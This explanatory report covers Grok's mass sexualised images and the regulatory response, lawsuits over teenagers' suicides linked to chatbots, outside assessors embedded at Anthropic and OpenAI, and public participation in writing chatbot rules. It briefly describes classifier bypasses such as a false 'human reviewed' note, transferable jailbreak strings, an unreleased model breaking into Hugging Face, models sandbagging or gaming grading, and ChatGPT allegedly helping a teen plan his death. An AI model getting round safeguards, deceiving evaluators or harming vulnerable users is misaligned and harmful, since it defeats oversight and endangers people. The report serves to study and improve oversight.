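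On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

X first blamed users and threatened to suspend those who prompted Grok for illegal content, but announced no changes to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* reports that on the 9th, analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child abuse images.

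On 14 January X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the Grok account to edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. X would also block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal, DW reported. Most requests for bikinis then got no response, but Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits on editing did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

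### How many images?

The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's images, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them were sexualised, from which the centre estimated a total of about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests a total of about 23,000. Because that number is so small, sampling error alone means the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

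The centre counted men as well as women, and anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its count would include a picture like Musk's own. Neither analysis could establish how many of the people pictured had consented. The newspaper's figure of 1.8 million is more cautious, and a separate count supports it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day, a rate that would produce about 1.4 million in nine days.

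The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana and colleagues collected two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model picked out likely cases and a person reviewed each one. In 1,526 conversations, about 3%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The reviewer judged that the users in 57 of these were asking for pictures of themselves.

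The centre counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests, so the fall from 65% to 3% does not measure the effect of X's changes. Fontana and colleagues also had no data from before January. X had refused them official access, so they gathered the conversations through ten accounts of their own. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases they found, so suspending repeat offenders would have helped, at least until those users opened new accounts.

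### Who had warned xAI, and what would waiting have cost?

xAI had ample warning. In August 2025 it released a "Spicy" mode for its image and video generator, and within days fifteen groups asked federal and state authorities to investigate. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine* (2025), concerned sexual images of people who had not consented, the same harm that followed four months later. X's own safety teams had repeatedly told managers that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, according to former employees in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

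xAI had few people to act on these warnings. Its safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other competitors had several dozen, according to heise online's *Media report*. X was also a poor place to rely on removing images afterwards. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported sexual images to X as non-consensual and saw none removed in three weeks. When they reported images for breach of copyright, X took them down quickly.

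The most obvious missing safeguard was an effective block on sexualised edits of real people. X announced a block 16 days after launch, so delaying the launch by a few weeks would probably have left enough time to build at least that imperfect version. A request to change somebody's clothes can look harmless by itself, and checking it together with the photograph and the finished image would have taken more work.

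The larger loss would have been attention. On 6 January, while users were abusing the feature, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. The Independent reported that Grok also climbed to sixth among free apps in Apple's American store.

Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok. This could be true even if the estimate of 23,000 is correct, because it includes children in swimwear or sexual poses. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Grok posted the pictures from its own account, and only the company could make it refuse, though the company could fairly argue that the people who typed the requests were responsible.

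Plaintiffs in pending American lawsuits allege that xAI failed to adopt standard industry safeguards and trained Grok on child abuse material, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

### What regulators did

Governments in Asia acted fastest. India gave X 72 hours to report on what it had done, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok before X introduced its main restriction. X lost users as soon as the blocks began, whereas an investigation might lead to a fine years later.

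In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block the site. Ofcom could investigate X, where people shared the images, but it found that xAI, which built the image generator, was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

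In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X to illegal content and complaints to finish it sooner. It had made no findings by then, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented.

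The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks from their services every year, and before they add a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. One had rated the spread of child abuse material on X a "low risk item". So the EU already had a rule that should have made X examine the feature before launch, but the Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

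California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) contrasts Washington's inaction with the response in France, where authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. A law Congress passed in 2025 required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but gave them until May 2026 to comply.

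### The European ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited companies from offering AI systems that make child abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and has also prohibited the use of such systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

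The EU's ban on AI nudification apps also affects image generators built for other purposes. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), the provider of any image generator that could make nudified images must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before selling it in the EU. For a product like Grok, this amounts to a legal duty to have the safeguards ready at launch.

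The wording may still miss much of what happened on X. The clause on adults covers realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of a person in "sexually explicit activities" (as quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A fake picture of a woman in a bikini may fit neither description. In the spring sample of Grok conversations, 54% of the abusive requests involved a sexualised outfit and 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, with some overlap. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 and could clarify the boundary.

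Enforcement will be harder against small anonymous sites than against xAI. The day after the ban began, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification sites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too short to judge a law. The Commission has also sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about how their services lead people to these apps, an approach that may work better than pursuing each site.

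### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbots drew him into sexual and emotionally dependent conversations and that the company designed the app to keep children hooked.

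The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the harm.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation, and that the company compressed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, into one week so that it could launch ahead of Google. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it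 did not cut corners on those tests.

In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said Adam had thought about suicide before he ever used ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use and had got around its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Suicide usually has several causes, so the Raines may find it hard to prove that one product was decisive. But the terms of use are a weak defence, because a teenager in crisis is unlikely to consult them. On the day the family sued, OpenAI had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In November 2025 seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI, including the family of a 17-year-old who had died.

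### An inquiry and a series of late safeguards

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children before and after launch. The agency used its power to study an industry, which lets it compel answers but not penalize companies for what those answers reveal. It had good reason to include xAI, whose Grok app also offers AI companions. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a review of the chatbot for families, describes "a pattern of disregard for child safety".

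The companies changed their products during and after this period:

| Date | Company | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate, more restricted model for users under 18 |
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly reports to parents on a teenager's activity |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, including quiet hours and alerts about possible acute distress |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chats for users under 18, and age checks |
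| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates age and applies teenage settings when in doubt |
| January 2026 | Meta | A pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters |

Parental controls help only if a parent knows about the chatbot and the teenager agrees to link accounts. Age estimation does not depend on the parents, but it sometimes mistakes adults for children, and those adults must then submit a selfie or identity document to regain full access. It can also miss a child who writes like an adult.

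### Could the developers have known?

The general danger was foreseeable. In March 2023 Belgian newspapers reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on Chai, another companion app. Character.AI, which had opened to the public six months before those reports, had almost a year to respond to them before Sewell Setzer died. OpenAI listed emotional reliance among the risks of GPT-4o in a safety document of August 2024, shortly before Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork. None of this proves that a company could have predicted or prevented a particular death.

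Character.AI could have kept minors out of open-ended chats without losing a large share of its users. When it finally did so, it said that fewer than 10% of its users had reported being under 18, though some children had presumably lied about their age. OpenAI faced a harder choice. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million people a week, far too many for a small team to contact. Ending every such conversation may also leave someone with no one to talk to. However, OpenAI could have offered parental controls and alerts much earlier, since it released them within about a month of the lawsuit.

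The corrections took far longer than on X. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls more than five months after Adam Raine died. Journalists could count Grok's pictures within days because they were public, but the teenagers' conversations were private, and outsiders learned of them only when parents searched their children's phones and went to court. OpenAI could examine its own records, and according to the Raines it had already flagged the messages.

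### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. A company must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring people at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, it must report to the state each year on those referrals.

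If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Unlike Grok's victims in Britain and the EU, families therefore don't have to wait for a regulator.

The main weakness of SB 243 is that some of its duties towards children apply only when a company "knows" a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages has fewer duties. Another California law will partly close this gap from 2027 by requiring operating systems to pass a user's age range to apps. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it could amount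 to a complete ban for minors. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18.

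## What do outside researchers add to the design of safeguards?

The X employees and outside groups who warned about xAI's image tools had no power to hold back the launch. An independent assessor, an outside body that examines a company's models or safety practices, may do better if it sees a system before launch and can publish its findings. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let assessors work inside their offices, but both companies kept some control over what the public would learn.

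### What outsiders have found

Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers, and it gave UK AISI and CAISI early versions to attack. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found that they could get content past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. This time Anthropic changed the underlying design, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

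People who build a filter tend to test it against the attacks they thought of while building it. Government testers also knew about intelligence work and cyberattacks. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but it would gain little by inventing a flaw serious enough to force a redesign.

Outsiders also have less to gain from a launch than employees, many of whom own shares in the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold is often ambiguous, and a company has a reason to decide that it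 hasn't if crossing would mean extra work. METR's disagreement doesn't prove that Anthropic reasoned this way, but it gave readers a second opinion from people who had seen the private version of Anthropic's report.

Outsiders can also find weaknesses that several companies share. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used freely downloadable models to develop strings of apparent gibberish that made a model answer harmful requests. The same strings worked, with varying success, on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

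Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies act against their developers' wishes. The four companies would probably not show each other that much, although OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, as VentureBeat reported.

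### Four levels of access

Researchers with only public access use the product as any customer would. They can publish without anyone's permission, but they can't see why a model refused a request or what happens in other people's conversations. The researchers who studied Grok in the spring of 2026 had only this kind of access.

A company can also give researchers special access. Anthropic gave the government testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt, so they could see which attacks were getting closer to succeeding. OpenAI let some assessors of GPT-5 read the model's reasoning, which can reveal that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

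Assessors with access to documents and staff can check a company's argument as well as its model. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) published an original review and an updated one, which covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

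An embedded assessor works inside the company, often for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model could not have caught problems like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from internal use, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. The Hugging Face case supports this conclusion, though Apollo has an interest in it because it does this work.

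The more access a company gives outside researchers, the more control it has over them. Nobody had to approve the Grok study, but OpenAI must approve every member of an embedded team.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners in the largest banks.

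METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

Anthropic had broader power to redact METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence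 had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they might have interpreted differently.

The report nevertheless raised concern that companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and led some people to call for regulation of the practice, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

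*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and it has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. This last point is the main weakness in the comparison with banks, because a bank cannot refuse its examiners access. METR's disclosure and its disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold count in its favour, but neither gives it any power over the company.

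Access is also of little use to people who don't know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that her company is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

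### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" too, on 12 September. Two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encourages models to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice.
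- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to check whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the grading.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

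Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees, stating that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

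OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Its caution is understandable in a pilot, since an assessor with unrestricted access to the company's messages could accidentally leak a lot. But a worried employee is less likely to speak up if the assessor must report being approached.

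OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify when the finding concerns the company's conduct and would not help attackers.

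Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than those in the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, under which assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

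Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so under this restriction Transluce could not have told the public about a similar problem. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

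That committee is also the assessors' best chance of affecting a launch. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that an assessor can stop or delay a release, but OpenAI's committee can, and Transluce can take its concerns directly to the members. The committee can act on a finding only if it arrives in time, however, and Apollo's four months of work will run into 2027, regardless of what OpenAI launches in the meantime.

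OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results, but some decline the money. Transluce takes no money for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR has said in the past that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. OpenAI treats the four agreements as part of keeping its promises under the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

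### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company such as OpenAI, so they test products from ordinary accounts. Testing a safeguard often means trying to break it, which companies' terms of use usually forbid. A company can close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, a researcher might also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and about copyright law's ban on getting around technical locks.

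Closed accounts are the more common problem. The image generator company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its generator reproduced film frames. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from other causes, such as companies' terms of service.

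A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow published rules. It cannot bind a prosecutor, but it makes prosecution less likely because the company has authorised the testing. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers. That policy applies more clearly to someone who finds a way into a server than to someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm.

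*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws, modelled on the one that software companies use. Researchers would follow common rules of conduct and submit a standard form that describes the flaw and how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover harmful behaviour as well as security holes, and offer a safe harbour to the people who use them. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company whose systems might have the same flaw. This would have been useful in 2023, when Zou's group had to contact several companies itself.

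Developers could object that a broad safe harbour would protect criminals who call themselves researchers, but the published rules would address much of this concern, for example by forbidding testers to keep personal data or use what they find. The volume of reports is a harder problem, because almost any user can make a chatbot produce something objectionable, and a company flooded with trivial reports may overlook the serious ones. A standard form would help staff sort the reports, but someone would still have to read them.

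Companies have adopted these ideas only in part. By 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had programmes that rewarded people for reporting security flaws and gave them some legal protection. OpenAI invites reports from hackers "acting in good faith". But Longpre and colleagues had noted in an earlier paper that Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers could not be sure beforehand that they would be protected. The programmes also dealt mainly with conventional security. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid selected participants to find universal jailbreaks. This is a useful extension, but it still leaves out uninvited researchers and many other kinds of harm.

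### Does company money bend research?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. From the 1950s, cigarette makers paid for research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies similarly fund research to look responsible, influence universities, steer the questions that scientists ask and find sympathetic academics. They found that most of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies.

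Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and campaigners. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. Ochigame (2019) argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* that companies promoted this sort of ethics work to avoid binding law.

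There are good objections to the tobacco comparison. An AI developer can repair a faulty classifier and often wants to know about the fault, whereas a cigarette maker could not fix its product, so honest research could only hurt it. Companies also own the models and most of the computing power, so researchers who refused all help from them would have to give up much of the most useful work. Researchers who are funded by companies or otherwise depend on them do publish results the companies don't welcome, as METR did about Anthropic's threshold. Nor does the fact that a professor took company money show that it changed the professor's conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla's figures cannot establish that it did.

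The argument that companies can steer which questions researchers ask is stronger, because it does not require anyone to falsify a result. OpenAI's four assessments all concern how models behave during training and internal use, or whether the company can detect misbehaviour there. These subjects are important, but none of the four teams will examine how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager over several months, which is the subject of several lawsuits against the company. Even if each assessor did excellent, independent work, the public would still learn mostly about the risks OpenAI chose.

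The comparison also fits better when a finding is hard to fix. A company will welcome a report of a flaw in a filter, but may be less pleased to read that it cannot safely release a model. Assessors know that the company decides whether to invite them back. Public funding would reduce this pressure. UK AISI is already publicly funded but still depends on the companies for access.

### Designing a safeguard or inspecting it

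In co-design, outside researchers help decide what a safeguard will be and have some power over the result. They need to get involved while the company can still change the design easily, and to test the revised version. The company should also have to explain in writing why it rejected a recommendation, because if it can ignore their advice without telling anyone, it is only consulting them.

The work on Anthropic's classifiers came close to this. The government testers attacked prototypes before launch, were in daily contact with the engineers at critical times, and led Anthropic to change the basic design. But they had no formal power, and Anthropic decided which changes to make.

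OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Its staff retrained the model to make it as dangerous as they could, to estimate what a criminal might achieve with a downloaded copy. Repeating the experiment would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise the method over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response, and published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. The assessors did not decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

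Most of the embedded work announced in 2026 is inspection, though it starts earlier than the old tests of finished models. Transluce will judge tests that OpenAI has already written. Goodfire's role is closer to co-design, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

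People who help to build a safeguard have a stake in its success, so they are poorly placed to certify it. For the same reason, many countries bar financial auditors from auditing accounts they prepared. A developer could avoid this conflict by using different organisations to help build a safeguard and to test it. For example, OpenAI could ask Goodfire to help improve its monitoring and leave the testing to METR, which has provisionally agreed to assess the company's monitors again.

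## Should the people affected help to design safeguards?

AI companies choose outside assessors for their knowledge of models rather than their experience of being harmed by one. An affected community is a group of people who bear the effects of an AI system, whether or not they use it. One example is the women whose photographs Grok altered, who could become victims without having a Grok account. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked thousands of people how AI should behave, and have changed a few products as a result. However, they mostly asked the general public rather than the people at greatest risk.

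### Why ask them?

People who live with a system's effects notice harms that its designers miss, as *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) argues from earlier research. For example, a woman who had found a fake picture of herself in a bikini could have told xAI that blocking nudity would not be enough.

Experts may also miss some harms, because a benchmark measures only those that its designers thought to include. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025. Almost 94% relied on automated metrics, scores that a computer calculates from a model's output. Research on harm to Black communities used other evidence more often. Of 77 papers that named these communities, 21% drew on evidence from participants and 19% on systems already in use. This difference is partly due to subject matter, because about a third of the safety papers studied the inner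 workings of models, which interviews cannot reveal.

People who bear a risk also have a claim to a say in it, even if they know nothing that the experts don't. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the principle that people affected by a policy should be able to comment on it and understand the reasons for it. *The Right to AI* (2025) extends this to developing and governing AI systems. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to Sam Altman's remark that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Altman may be right that the benefits outweigh the harms, but the people harmed have not agreed to this. Elected governments could represent them, as they represent pedestrians when they regulate cars, but that argument is weaker in the United States, where Congress has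 passed no general law on AI safeguards.

Finally, people may accept a rule more readily if they helped to write it, even when they would have preferred a different one. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, says in the lab's *People Shaping AI* that public involvement builds trust. There is little evidence for this. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), two teams found that people who took part in a discussion became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. But hundreds of millions of other users took no part, and the involvement of a thousand strangers may not make them more willing to accept a rule.

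### Informing, consulting and sharing power

Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Participation* (1969), written about American city planning, ranks kinds of participation by how much power they give to citizens. The ladder has eight rungs in three groups. The examples in the table apply these rungs to an AI company.

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's name for the group | What an AI company might do |
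|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Nonparticipation | Hold a meeting with victims to calm them down |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | Announce a filter, survey people about it, or give a victim one seat on a committee |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Share the decision about the filter with an outside group, or hand it over |

Arnstein called participation without a transfer of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", because it let those in charge claim that they had considered everyone. The OECD's *Citizen participation in the age of artificial intelligence* uses a less demanding scale of information, consultation and engagement.

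Co-design starts at the partnership rung of the ladder. The ladder measures only how much power people have, so a higher rung does not guarantee a better safeguard. A company that surveys people and acts on what it learns may protect them better than a badly informed committee with a veto.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write the principles for an experimental version of Claude. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles. In this method, called Constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers against the principles, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

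Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults for *Collective Constitutional AI*. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let them match it by race. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.

The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on each other's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. After voting on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, people could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a principle could not give the model the ability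 to do that.

### How Polis scores agreement

Polis sorts participants into groups that voted alike. For each group, it then estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement:

(members who agree + 1) / (members who voted + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. They also stop a few votes from counting too much. If only two members have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 3/4, not 1.

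Polis multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get the statement's score. Suppose there is one group of 900 people and another of 100, and everybody votes on two statements:

| | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Total supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% agree: 856/902 = 0.949 | 10% agree: 11/102 = 0.108 | 865 | 0.10 |
| Statement B | 70% agree: 631/902 = 0.700 | 71/102 = 0.696, also 70% | 700 | 0.49 |

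A simple vote would favour A, which has 165 more supporters. Polis scores B almost five times as high because most of the smaller group rejects A.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication answers part of this objection, since a large group cannot outvote a small one. But Polis builds its groups from people's votes, not from their exposure to harm. If 30 of the 1,000 participants use wheelchairs and differ from everyone else only on accessibility, Polis will probably scatter them across both groups, so their objections will hardly lower a score. A company that wants to protect a particular community would have to count that community's votes separately.

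Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so a cut-off that suits one project may be far too strict for another with more groups.

### From votes to a trained model

Participants in the Anthropic experiment fell into two groups based on their votes, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. Statement B would have failed.

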